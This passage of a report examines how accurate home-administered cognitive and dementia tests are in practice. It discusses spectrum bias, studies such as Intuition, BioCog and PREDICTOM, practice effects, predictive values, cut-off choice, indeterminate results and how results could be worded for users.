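Several of these items would change how a reader sees the studies above. One covers indeterminate results, and how those are handled makes the difference between 56% and 82% for Cognivue. The item on intended users would have required Howard and colleagues to explain what a sample with 14 epilepsy patients and nine people over 65 implies for dementia screening. They instead followed CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials. It suits the random order in which patients took the tests, but it was written mainly for trials that compare treatments.

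## Whether accuracy holds when people test themselves at home

A home tool can be less accurate than its published figures because its users and the test setting differ from those in the validation studies. Home users mostly have mild problems or none, and many have depression, poor hearing or other conditions that can lower a score. They also take the test on whatever device they own, with nobody there to explain the instructions or remove distractions.

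Researchers can measure these effects separately. To see how testing conditions affect scores, they can test the same people with and without supervision, allowing for the effect of practice. They can also give the tool in the same way to a new group to see how accuracy changes with the people tested. A study of typical users testing themselves at home captures both effects together, but it is the hardest kind to run because researchers still have to establish which users are impaired.

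### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias arises when a study's participants are easier to tell apart than the people who will use the tool. It is common when researchers recruit patients from a clinic and healthy volunteers from elsewhere. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes such patients as "the sickest of the sick" and such volunteers as the "healthiest of the healthy". Testing a tool on these patients inflates its sensitivity, and testing it on these volunteers inflates its specificity.

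Suppose a tool flags people at the rates below, and a developer tests it on 100 dementia patients and 100 healthy volunteers before releasing it to the public. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Share the tool flags | People in the study | Home users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 95% | 100 | 20 |
| MCI | 55% | 0 | 80 |
| Unimpaired and otherwise well | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Unimpaired, but depressed, sleeping badly or hard of hearing | 25% | 0 | 100 |

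In the study, the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. Among the home users, it flags 19 people with dementia and 44 with MCI, so its sensitivity is 63%. It also flags 30 of the 200 unimpaired people, so its specificity is 85%. The tool and the way people use it are the same in both groups.

The radiology paper cites a review of 184 accuracy studies. In that review, studies that recruited patients and controls separately overstated performance about threefold, on a measure based on odds, compared with studies that recruited everyone together. Conversely, a study that includes only people with MCI will understate how well a tool recognises dementia.

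### Intuition

The accuracy study closest to ordinary home use is Intuition, which the drug company Biogen ran with Apple. More than 23,000 people across the United States took cognitive tests by themselves on their own iPhones and computers, and wore an Apple Watch. *Digital detection of MCI* (Butler, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 16,234 people with and without cognitive complaints and 556 people with an MCI diagnosis. The AUROC for distinguishing the people with MCI was 0.72 for a brief phone test, about the same as for a 30-minute set of tests on a computer or iPad. It rose to 0.80 when people repeated short tests at different times of day and the model used both their average score and how much their scores varied.

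An AUROC of 0.80 still leaves many errors. If scores for people with and without MCI followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that correctly cleared 90% of people without MCI would detect about 32% of people with MCI after one test and 46% after repeated tests.

These figures also depend on how the 556 people got their diagnosis, which Butler and colleagues do not explain. According to Alzforum's *Mobile Devices Track Brain Health in 23,000 People*, a news report on the study's first paper in 2025, clinics referred some participants with confirmed MCI, and others reported that a clinician had diagnosed them. About half of the people invited to a video appointment accepted and took a remote version of the MoCA. Nearly all the clinic patients scored in the MCI range, compared with about 73% of those who had reported their own diagnosis. In its first attempt at classification, the team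 excluded self-reported cases that neither a video appointment nor medical records had confirmed. If the 2026 analysis followed the same rule, its reference standard was reasonable for the people with MCI.

A bigger worry is that some of the 16,234 people in the comparison group are likely to have had undiagnosed MCI, which would make the published AUROC somewhat too low. People known to have MCI made up only about 3% of the sample, whereas estimates for older adults run from 20% to 24%. Intuition's volunteers were fairly young, with an average age of about 66, and probably healthier than most, which may explain part of the gap.

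In the first paper, questionnaires about people's own cognitive difficulties identified MCI with 79% accuracy, by Alzforum's account, compared with 66% for the 30-minute test. Combining them with demographic details gave 85%. Jason Hassenstab of Washington University in St. Louis called this circular, because self-report had helped to define the groups. People who notice that their memory is failing are more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis, so a questionnaire may partly identify people who already know they have a problem. Paul Butler, the paper's lead author, gave Alzforum another explanation, which could also be right. He was not surprised by the result, because questionnaires help to pick out people who score in the middle of the range but used to do much better.

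Intuition also enrolled only 23,004 of the 126,640 people who downloaded its app. As the last step of enrollment, people had to finish the 30-minute test, though any score was acceptable. Biogen's registry entry, *An Observational Study Using Multimodal Sensors to Measure Cognitive Health in Adults*, shows that the study also excluded people who reported having dementia or needing help with basic activities such as dressing. Intuition therefore provides evidence about MCI in people who can manage a phone and a computer, but almost none about dementia.

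### Smaller studies in people's homes

The Seattle-Groningen Memory Assessment is an eight-minute weekly online quiz. It shows people pairs, such as a country and its capital, then tests them on each pair with four possible answers. The software models the strength of a memory as *t*^(−*d*), where *t* is the time since the person saw the pair and *d* is larger in people who forget faster. After 100 seconds, a memory has a quarter of the strength it had after one second if *d* is 0.3, and a tenth if *d* is 0.5. The software estimates how fast a person forgets from the accuracy and speed of their answers, and uses that estimate to schedule when each pair appears again. Someone with a poor memory therefore sees fewer pairs, each more often, and still gets most answers right.

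*Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* (Hake, van der Velde and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 people followed for up to a year. Twenty-four had amnestic MCI, diagnosed by a neurologist or geriatric psychiatrist with the help of full neuropsychological testing. The accuracy of "up to 87%" in the abstract is an AUROC of 0.87 for each person's average over many sessions. For a single session, the AUROC was 0.82. The MoCA reached 0.86 in the same people, but they took it at the research centre, and it may have influenced their diagnoses.

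The 27 controls came from the same Alzheimer's research centre, had no reported decline and averaged more than 17 years of education, so spectrum bias is likely. Men made up 19 of the 24 people with MCI but only 8 of the 27 controls, so a test that labelled every man impaired would have had an AUROC of 0.75 in this sample. Men also scored lower on the quiz. After the researchers adjusted for sex, age and other factors, the gap between the MCI and control groups shrank from about 20 points to 12. Adding sex to the model did not significantly improve its accuracy, which suggests that the quiz does measure memory, but a sample of 51 is too small and too unbalanced to establish how accurate the quiz is.

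Other home studies have not produced an accuracy figure. Porta‐Mas, Brugulat‐Serrat and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised remote cognitive assessment predicts mild cognitive impairment*, invited people by email to take FLAME, a set of online tests of memory, attention and reasoning. The 249 who completed it came from two cohorts, one of people with normal cognition and one of patients with complaints or MCI. Several scores predicted MCI after adjustment for age, sex and education. The team reported odds ratios, which measure how strongly a score is associated with MCI but not how many cases a cut-off would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

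The University of Exeter's finger-prick study most closely resembled the home kits that companies might sell. It drew on PROTECT, an online study in which more than 30,000 people in the UK take regular cognitive tests. According to LabMedica's *At-Home Blood and Cognitive Tests Support Dementia Risk Stratification* (2026), 174 PROTECT members posted blood samples. Their online test scores correlated with two proteins in the blood, most strongly with p-tau217, and the researchers sorted participants into low, medium and high risk. The study compared one home measurement with another, and LabMedica reports no clinical diagnoses, so the results cannot show whether people in the low-risk group were well. The researchers still suggest that such people could be reassured.

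A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used home visits instead. Forty-five people from its Alzheimer's research centre took a tablet test called TabCAT at home, where a phlebotomist also drew their blood, and repeated both procedures at the centre. Seven had dementia and 14 had MCI; few other home studies have included people with dementia. The home test separated the 21 impaired people from the 24 unimpaired ones with an AUROC of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99), a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Scores at home and at the centre correlated at 0.85 for one task and 0.82 for another.

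Those correlations are encouraging because they come from the same people in both settings, so they bear directly on whether testing at home rather than in a clinic changes scores. The accuracy is less certain because, with 21 impaired people, each one the tool misses lowers sensitivity by nearly five percentage points. Participants who already belong to a research centre have also usually taken many cognitive tests, and a professional came to the house, which would not happen with an app sold to the public.

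### BioCog in primary care

*Primary care detection of Alzheimer's disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* (Tideman, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a test is used with a new group of patients, although it was not a home study. In the test, BioCog, people spend 11 minutes on a tablet memorising ten words, matching symbols against the clock and giving the date. The researchers built a scoring model from 223 patients at specialist memory clinics in Sweden, fixed the cut-offs, and then tested the model in 403 patients from 19 primary care centres. The primary care patients were older, had less education and more often had cardiovascular disease (75% compared with 54%). Their doctors would ordinarily have referred only 29% of them to a specialist.

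| | Specialist clinics | Primary care |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy with one cut-off | 89% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 88% |
| Specificity | 89% | 82% |
| Accuracy with two cut-offs | 96% | 90% |
| Indeterminate with two cut-offs | 18% | 18% |

Almost all of the loss was in specificity, so BioCog raised more false alarms in primary care. More varied illness among the unimpaired patients could explain this, but so could two other differences. The specialist-clinic figures came from the patients whose data were used to develop the model, which tends to inflate measured accuracy. The reference standard also differed slightly, because the specialist clinics had not used the same 30-minute test battery and the researchers approximated it from similar tests.

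The 90% accuracy with two cut-offs applies only to the 329 of the 403 primary care patients who received a definite result. So about 73% of all 403 patients received a correct, definite result.

With one cut-off, BioCog was 85% accurate, compared with 73% for the primary care physicians, who had examined the patients, given them the MMSE and MoCA and seen a brain scan. The comparison somewhat favours BioCog because patients counted as impaired if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on the test battery. A cognitive test should predict the results of other cognitive tests better than a physician's judgement of whether someone has MCI. When Tideman and colleagues instead used a rating that takes account of daily function, BioCog's accuracy fell to 82%, still higher than the physicians'.

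None of this establishes how BioCog would perform at home. Tideman and colleagues suggest remote testing as a possible use but report no results for it. Their primary care patients all had symptoms, and 57% were impaired. The doctors had already left out people whose difficulties clearly came from depression or poor sleep. Such people could use a home test, and might well want to. BioCog's specificity fell by seven percentage points with a modest change of patients, so it could fall further among the general public.

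### PREDICTOM

PREDICTOM, the European project described earlier, is designed to supply much of the missing evidence. Brem, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Alzheimer’s disease in the community using an AI-driven screening platform*, set out three stages:

1. At home, 4,000 people aged 50 or over complete questionnaires, cognitive tests, a hearing test, a webcam eye-tracking task and a simulated cash withdrawal. They also collect saliva and finger-prick blood. All this adds up to more than two hours.
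2. At a clinic, 415 people at high risk and 200 at low risk have an MRI scan, an EEG session that includes Fastball, a blood draw and further tests. They repeat the finger-prick under supervision, so the team can check whether people collect usable samples on their own.
3. The same 615 people have a lumbar puncture or an amyloid PET scan, and an expert committee agrees a diagnosis.

This is a much stronger reference standard than any of the home studies above has used, but the study's recruitment rules will limit what it can show. Participants need at least one risk factor, such as memory complaints, a parent or sibling with dementia, or high blood pressure, and cannot already have a diagnosis of MCI or dementia. In the UK and Norway, they must already belong to PROTECT or its Norwegian counterpart, so many will have taken online cognitive tests before. One of PREDICTOM's two risk models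 also uses PROTECT members' results to define normal performance, according to *Risk stratification for the enrichment of potential high‐risk groups*. Someone new to such tests might look worse by comparison.

The second and third stages also have some spectrum bias, because the team takes only people from the top and bottom of the risk range. About 85% of participants fall in between and never reach a clinic. They are probably the hardest to classify, so accuracy figures that leave them out are likely to be too high for home users in general.

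PREDICTOM has not yet published sensitivity or specificity for the home stage, and its results so far concern feasibility. By November 2025, 905 people had consented and 832 had passed through the first checks on their home data. Only 1.4% had dropped out, but participants had sent 549 queries to the helpdesks. PREDICTOM has since selected people for possible clinical follow-up.

Even PREDICTOM's "home" stage does not always take place at home. *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease using an AI driven screening platform*, an earlier conference abstract by Brem, Khan and colleagues (2025), describes some sites as "quasi-remote", meaning that participants do the home tasks in a clinic. The team plans to compare these sites with the remote ones, which could help show what difference the setting makes.

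### What can go wrong without supervision

"Self-administered" can also describe a test that someone takes under observation. *CogniPaz, an Ecologically Oriented Gamified mHealth Tool for Detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Estebas-Armas, Medina-López and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a tablet test that 84 people took in a quiet hospital room, with a researcher there to clarify tasks and fix technical problems. Everyone finished, and the AUROC for separating people with MCI from healthy controls was 0.88. The test might be as accurate at home, but the study did not examine that.

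The most direct evidence on whether supervision matters comes from BrainCheck, a company whose ten-to-fifteen-minute test is also part of PREDICTOM. In *Reliability of remote self-administered digital cognitive assessments* (Huynh, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 46 people took the test remotely twice, once alone and once with a coordinator on the phone or a video call. Agreement between the sessions ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, and average scores barely differed, which suggests that healthy people can follow the instructions by themselves.

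However, every participant came through the personal networks of BrainCheck's employees and had described themselves as cognitively healthy. People with impairment are the most likely to need the coordinator. In a dementia test, the comparison matters most for memory, but the memory tasks were too easy for this group, who recognised more than 18 of 20 words correctly on average. Scores were so close to the maximum that the researchers could not calculate meaningful agreement for memory accuracy and had to include reaction times to get a figure.

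Huynh and colleagues name interruptions as a risk of remote testing but did not measure them. Hake and colleagues have indirect evidence. When they checked how well their model predicted response times, they removed the 2.5% of answers that took less than 0.3 seconds or more than 15 seconds, as probable slips or lapses of attention. They also analysed only full sessions, so their accuracy figures do not cover people who are interrupted and stop early.

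A relative who helps someone open the app probably makes the score more accurate, but one who supplies a forgotten word may hide the problem the test is meant to find. The accuracy figures above don't separate people who had help from people who didn't. An app could ask whether anyone else was in the room, but families who see the test as something to pass may not answer honestly.

**Hearing and eyesight.** Someone who mishears a word cannot recall it later, and the software may record a memory failure. PREDICTOM's home hearing test plays tones at four pitches into each ear through the participant's own earphones, with the device at full volume. Earphones vary, so this is a rough measure, but participants who go on to the clinic take a second test with calibrated headphones, and comparing the two should show how well the home version works. Eyesight has had less attention. Brem and colleagues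 had to leave sight loss out of their dementia risk model because they had too little data. PREDICTOM and the CogniPaz study excluded people whose sight or other impairments would have stopped them from completing the tests, so neither can show what happens when such people try the tests.

In the BrainCheck study, people using laptops were slower than people using iPhones at selecting scattered numbers in order, by 1.16 standard deviations. Tapping a target is quicker than moving a pointer to it. Only five people used an iPhone, so the true difference could be from 0.18 to 2.14 standard deviations. The other tasks showed no clear effect of device. BrainCheck compares each user with norms for the same type of device, which should reduce the problem. In a tool without such norms, a change of device could look like a change in cognition.

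The Seattle-Groningen test may have a related weakness. Hake and colleagues estimated how long people spent on everything except remembering, such as reading the question and moving a finger to the answer. This averaged 4.6 seconds in people with MCI and 1.8 seconds in controls. The researchers note that these estimates may not be independent of the memory score. If so, difficulty using the screen could account for some of the apparent fast forgetting.

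**Practice effects.** People often improve when they repeat a test, even if their cognition has not changed. In the BrainCheck study, participants matched symbols to digits faster in their second session, whether or not the coordinator was present. Changing the questions each time does not solve this, because people also learn how the task works.

Practice gains can add up when people take a test every week. Scores on the Seattle-Groningen test rose by 0.17 points a week in the controls, which Hake and colleagues describe as a 0.2% increase per assessment. That is about 9 points a year, while the adjusted gap between people with MCI and controls was only 12 points. In their data, MCI became the more likely diagnosis below a score of about 69. An unimpaired person who started at 66 would pass that level after 18 weeks through practice alone. People with MCI gained less, under 4 points a year,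 but that could still hide a real decline of the same size. The researchers expect the effect to be negligible with monthly testing. Slow improvement might also be a warning sign, and developers could design a tool to detect it if they had norms for how much people usually improve.

Boston University's *Study Finds Consumer Devices Can Be Used to Assess Brain Health* reports that over 90% of participants in the Intuition study kept to the protocol for at least a year. But Alzforum reports that while at least 80% of the older controls kept up the monthly computer test over a year, fewer than half of the people under 60 with MCI did. In both age groups, controls took the tests more regularly than people with MCI. All participants could keep the Apple Watch and earn up to $280, which gave them good reason to continue. In the Seattle-Groningen study, which also paid participants, nobody withdrew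 and people with MCI stayed almost as long as the controls.

When impaired people are the most likely to give up, accuracy among those who finish is misleading. Suppose 50 impaired people start a home test, 10 cannot complete it, and the tool flags 32 of the other 40. The developer can report a sensitivity of 80%, but the tool has found only 64% of the impaired people who tried it. Flagging everyone who didn't finish would raise the number found to 42, but it would also flag every unimpaired user who lost patience or whose device ran out of battery.

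## What a positive or negative result means for one person

Someone who gets a positive result from a home test wants to know how likely they are to be impaired. The positive predictive value answers this, because it is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who do not have it. Both depend on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people who take the test. Sensitivity and specificity do not give a person this likelihood, because they describe how the test performs in people whose condition researchers already know.

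### From accuracy to predictive value

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and 10% of them are impaired.

| | Impaired | Unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Negative result | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 people who test positive, 80 (37%) are impaired. Of the 785 who test negative, 765 (97%) are unimpaired. Most positive results are false alarms because there are nine times as many unimpaired people as impaired people, so a 15% error rate among the unimpaired produces 135 false positives, compared with 80 true ones.

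If 30% of the 1,000 are impaired, the same test gives 240 true positives and 105 false positives, so a positive result is correct 70% of the time. It also misses 60 impaired people and correctly clears 595 unimpaired people, so a negative result is correct 91% of the time.

For a prevalence *p*, the general formulas are:

Positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

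Negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / (specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*)

The 97% is high partly because 90% of these people were unimpaired to begin with. An app that cleared everyone without testing them would be right 90% of the time. A negative result lowers a person's chance of impairment from 10% to about 2.5%, which is useful, but the test still misses one impaired person in five.

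### How prevalence changes with age

The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* gives the share of Americans in each age group who have dementia that appears, from symptoms, to be due to Alzheimer's disease. The table's predictive values assume a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% at every age.

| Age | Alzheimer's dementia | Positive result right | Negative result right |
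|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 5.2% | 23% | 99% |
| 75–84 | 13.8% | 46% | 96% |
| 85 and over | 35.8% | 75% | 88% |

A positive result is therefore probably wrong for a 70-year-old but probably right for an 88-year-old. In practice, specificity may well be lower in the oldest group, where more people have poor hearing, poor eyesight and other illnesses.

Prevalence also depends on what the tool is meant to detect. The same report cites estimates that 10% of Americans aged 65 and over have dementia and another 22% have MCI. The 10% and 30% in the worked example could therefore describe the same people, depending on whether a positive result means "dementia" or "any impairment", though the tool would probably detect a smaller share of the milder cases. Estimates also differ between countries. *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm*,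 a study of 1,037 people aged 65 and over in Northern Ireland, classified 6.2% as having dementia and 15.8% as having MCI. At a combined prevalence of 22% instead of 32%, a positive result from the example test would be right 60% of the time instead of 72%.

Blood tests show the same pattern. Aarsland and colleagues calculated predictive values for p-tau217 as a test for Alzheimer's pathology in Norway. Among people aged 70 to 74, 59.9% of positive results were correct, compared with 92.6% among those aged 90 or over. The share of negative results that were correct fell from 97.9% to 84.9%. These figures assume the test is as accurate as earlier studies reported. When the team allowed for the possibility that those studies somewhat overstated its accuracy, the share of positive results that were correct in the younger group dropped to 52.9%.

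### Worried users and the general public

People who download an app because they keep losing track of conversations are more likely to be impaired than a pharmacy's older customers in general. A positive result will therefore be right more often for the app's users, even if both groups are tested with the same code and cut-off.

Tideman and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 87% for BioCog in a primary care group where 57% of patients were impaired. In a group where 10% were impaired, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 35%.

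Worry about memory is a fairly weak sign of impairment. According to the Alzheimer's Association, 17.1% of Americans aged 65 and over report that their memory or thinking is getting worse, often because of treatable conditions that can also lower test scores. Suppose that 30% of worried users are impaired, but the test's specificity among worried users is 75% instead of 85%. A positive result would then be right 58% of the time, not 70%. A developer who adjusts only for the higher prevalence among worried users will overstate how often a positive result is right.

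Clinicians can start from a better estimate than prevalence alone. They combine it with the patient's history, symptoms and examination to judge the chance of disease before the test, which is called the pre-test probability. Hazan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cut‐points and gray zones*, show how much this matters for a blood test with 90% sensitivity and specificity:

| Chance of disease before the test | Positive result right | Negative result right |
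|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% |

The test is most informative when the clinician is unsure. When the result contradicts a confident clinical assessment, Hazan and colleagues suggest a second test. An app has only the information the user enters, so it should at least ask for the person's age and why they are taking the test.

### A cut-off is a judgement about harm

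Most tools calculate a score or a probability, and someone must decide how high it has to be before the app advises the user to see a doctor. Let *p* be the user's chance of being impaired, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Referring the user has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and not referring them has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Referral is therefore better when *p* is greater than:

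C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A cut-off of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The relative harm of the two errors can also be worked out from the cut-off. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

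The harm of a miss here means the extra harm compared with finding the condition. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019), Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimate that 95% of women whose cancer is missed die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found, so a miss adds 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery severely harms about 5% of women without cancer, so the cut-off is 5 / (5 + 80), or 6%. For dementia, this subtraction could raise the cut-off. If finding someone's impairment early does little to help them, missing it does little extra harm, and only a high probability would justify the worry and expense of a referral.

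People weigh these harms differently. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries about the ovarian model, the clinicians' suggested cut-offs ranged from 5% to 40%, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). A 5% cut-off means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true one, and a 40% cut-off means accepting up to three for every two. The right cut-off also depends on what follows a positive result. Wynants and colleagues note that it should be higher for surgery than for a scan, and that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long because they delay care for people who need it. An app could reasonably suggest a repeat test at a lower probability than it would suggest seeing a specialist.

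The formula also shows who would benefit from a test. In the example with 10% prevalence, a person's chance of impairment is 37% after a positive result and about 2.5% after a negative one. The test helps someone who would see a doctor at a 20% chance, because they would go after a positive result but not after a negative one. Someone who considers both errors equally bad, and so would go only at 50%, would stay at home after either result. Someone who would go at 2% would see a doctor even after a negative result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out this idea for doctors, with one threshold for testing and another for treating without a test.

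Many developers choose the cut-off that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a method called Youden's index, without considering the relative harm of misses and false alarms. BioCog's single cut-off was chosen this way. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) proves that the method still implicitly weights the two errors, and that the weighting changes with prevalence. If 25% of people are impaired, one miss counts as much as three false alarms, but if 75% are impaired, one false alarm counts as much as three misses. It is hard to see why anyone's view of the two errors should change in that way.

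A probability calculated for one group can be wrong for another. BioCog's cut-off was a modelled probability of 57.5% in memory-clinic patients, of whom 53% were impaired. If the score otherwise worked the same way in a group where 10% were impaired, a person exactly at that cut-off would have only about a 12% chance of impairment. An app that still reported 57.5% would wrongly tell that person they were probably impaired.

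### Two cut-offs and an indeterminate zone

Scores near a cut-off are the most likely to be on the wrong side of it, as *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* points out. A developer can therefore set two cut-offs and draw no conclusion from scores between them.

*Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* supplies a good example, although it concerns a blood test in clinics. Among primary care patients in Sweden, the test's accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's pathology was 85% with one cut-off. With two, it was 92%, but 16% of patients fell in the middle and did not count. For every 1,000 patients, that works out roughly as follows:

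| | One cut-off | Two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 850 | 770 |
| Wrong answer | 150 | 70 |
| No answer | 0 | 160 |

The second cut-off removes about 80 wrong answers and 80 right ones. The single cut-off did no better than a coin toss for people who scored between the two cut-offs, so withholding their results loses very little. However, these 160 people have taken a test and still need another way to find out.

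The reported accuracy rose by seven points even though fewer patients got a correct result. A study that reports only the 92% makes the test look better than it is, as the manufacturer's figure for Cognivue did by leaving out the intermediate scores. A developer can raise the figure further by widening the intermediate zone. Hazan and colleagues cite research on p-tau217 in which this zone held between 13.5% and 41.0% of participants, depending on how strict the cut-offs were.

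*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting positive, indeterminate and negative results separately, and counting each indeterminate result as an error when calculating accuracy. By this method, the Swedish blood test with two cut-offs is about 77% accurate. The method is harsh, since an indeterminate result usually does less harm than a wrong one, but it stops developers from improving their figures by giving fewer people a definite result.

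Indeterminate results are more common in older people. Among cognitively unimpaired people without amyloid, Mammel and colleagues found intermediate p-tau217 levels in 13.1% overall and in 32.5% of those aged 80 to 85. A kit that performed the same way would leave about a third of its healthy users in their early eighties without an answer.

Some tests report a probability for the middle group. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a blood test called PrecivityAD2 for people who already have symptoms. According to HealthDay (2026), 17.3% of trial participants had a "likely positive" result. These results were correct 77.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% for positive results. A "likely positive" result is more useful to a patient and doctor than no result.

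Often the best response to an indeterminate result is to wait. Hazan and colleagues describe a fictional 71-year-old, Mrs Thompson, who forgets names and has trouble with crosswords. Her doctor puts the chance of Alzheimer's disease at about 50%. Her blood test result is intermediate and her MRI shows only normal ageing, so the estimate is unchanged. She has also been taking an antihistamine that can affect memory. The doctor explains the uncertainty and arranges to test her cognition again in six to twelve months. Someone who got the same result from a home kit might never mention the antihistamine to a doctor.

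### Testing every month

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If an unimpaired person takes 12 tests in a year, each with a 15% false positive rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.85¹², or 86%.

A person's repeated test results are not independent, because some causes of a low score persist. Someone with poor hearing or little schooling may score badly every month, while someone who has always been quick may never come near the cut-off. If errors came only from such lasting traits, the test would flag the same 15% of unimpaired people each time. The true share flagged at least once therefore lies between 15% and the 86% expected if results were independent.

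The table below gives rough estimates of this. The estimates assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width, that one test has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and that any two of a person's scores correlate at 0.7 within each group.

| Rule | Impaired people flagged | Unimpaired people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 15% |
| Any one of 12 tests below the cut-off | 97% | 43% |
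| Average of 12 tests below its own cut-off | 88% | 15% |

When someone takes repeated tests, treating any one low score as a positive result catches nearly everyone who is impaired, but it flags almost three times as many unimpaired people as a single test does. Averaging the scores finds more impaired people than a single test, with no extra false alarms, because good and bad days partly cancel out. A night of poor sleep, for example, affects only one score in 12. Repeated phone tests improved detection similarly in the Intuition study.

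Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every test. If someone cannot hear the instructions, the average of 12 monthly scores will be precise but misleading. The average is also slow to show change, because a decline that began two months ago affects only two of the 12 scores. For monitoring, it is probably better to compare a person's recent average with their earlier one, after allowing for improvement from practice.

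### A blood test as the second step

A second test can sort the true positives from the false alarms. In the example with 10% prevalence, 80 of the 215 people with a positive result are impaired. Suppose all 215 take another test for the same condition, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity and makes errors unrelated to those of the home test. It would be positive for 72 of the 80 impaired people and about 14 of the 135 others, so 84% of the people with two positive results would be impaired.

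A blood test for p-tau217 detects Alzheimer's pathology rather than impairment, so it does not fit that description. Suppose the 80 people have dementia and the 135 are cognitively unimpaired. In the Norwegian survey, the blood test was positive in 60% of people with dementia and 24% of unimpaired people. At those rates, both tests would be positive in 48 people with dementia and 32 without it, so only 60% of people with two positive results would have dementia. About 15 others with dementia would have a negative blood test, probably because their dementia has a cause other than Alzheimer's. Their negative result would not mean that the home test was wrong.

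The phone test and the blood test may also tend to be wrong about the same people. Alzforum describes early results from REAL AD, a Swedish study in which more than 3,500 volunteers agreed to take repeated cognitive tests on their phones or computers. Among people classed as unimpaired, those with a positive p-tau217 blood test scored lower on the phone test. So unimpaired people flagged by a phone test are probably more likely than average to have a positive blood test. If 35% of them had one, instead of 24%, a positive result on both tests would be right about half the time.

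Age is another likely link between false positives on the two tests, since it lowers cognitive scores and, according to Mammel and colleagues, raises p-tau217. Kidney disease could have a similar effect, because any serious illness can lower cognitive scores, and Aarsland and colleagues found higher p-tau217 in people with poor kidney function. An 84-year-old with failing kidneys could therefore get false positives on both tests for the same reasons.

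Two-step testing works well in patients with symptoms. Tideman and colleagues simulated it with their primary care patients, using the blood test only for those BioCog classed as impaired. They aimed to identify people with cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease, as judged by dementia experts who had spinal fluid or PET results.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive result right |
|---|---|---|---|
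| Primary care physicians | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Blood test alone | 80% | 92% | 63% |
| BioCog, then blood test | 90% | 84% | 83% |

Requiring a positive result on both tests removed many of the false alarms, mostly because people who were not impaired did not get the blood test. It also lowered sensitivity from 92% to 84%, because the combination missed every patient that either test missed. Using two cut-offs for each test raised accuracy to 95% among patients with a definite result, but 30% had none, so only about two-thirds of all patients got a correct result.

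These results do not apply to someone who orders a blood kit after a bad score on an app. The Alzheimer's Association's *Clinical practice guideline for blood‐based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup* covers only people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or dementia who are being assessed in specialist care. Even for these patients, it recommends using a blood test for triage only if the test has at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and to confirm pathology only if both are at least 90%.

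### How to word a result

Although true, the statement "this test is 85% accurate" is misleading above a positive result, because users will naturally conclude that they have an 85% chance of being impaired. In the example with 10% prevalence, the chance is 37%.

Wynants and colleagues suggest explaining a risk as a count of people. For example, a predicted cancer risk of 30% means that about 30 of 100 women with that prediction would have cancer. They also argue for giving people the number, not just a label such as "high risk", because two people with almost the same risk can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, and because patients can apply their own threshold to a number. They argue this from reasoning and did not test what patients understand. Developers should therefore test their wording on older users, including some with MCI, by asking them afterwards what they think the result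 means.

For a 10% prevalence, a positive result might read:

> Your score was lower than we expect for your age. This does not mean you have dementia. Out of 100 people like you who get this result, about 37 have a memory or thinking problem and 63 do not. Poor sleep, low mood, hearing problems and some medicines can also lower a score. We suggest you show this result to your doctor.

The phrase "people like you" has to be accurate. A figure of 37 would be wrong for a 90-year-old, or for someone whose family has noticed a change, so the app should adjust it for age and symptoms or give a range. There also needs to be evidence that about 37 of every 100 users given that figure turn out to be impaired.

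A negative result could give the number of missed cases and advise the person to see a doctor if they or their family notice a change:

> Your score was in the expected range. Out of 100 people like you who get this result, 2 or 3 have a problem that the test missed. If you or someone close to you is worried about your memory, see your doctor anyway.

An app should not present an indeterminate result as a mild positive. It could say that the test did not give an answer and how often this happens, then suggest when to repeat it. Hazan and colleagues recommend that clinicians explain the possibility of an indeterminate result before a blood test, so patients can decide whether they still want it. An app can do the same on its opening screen.

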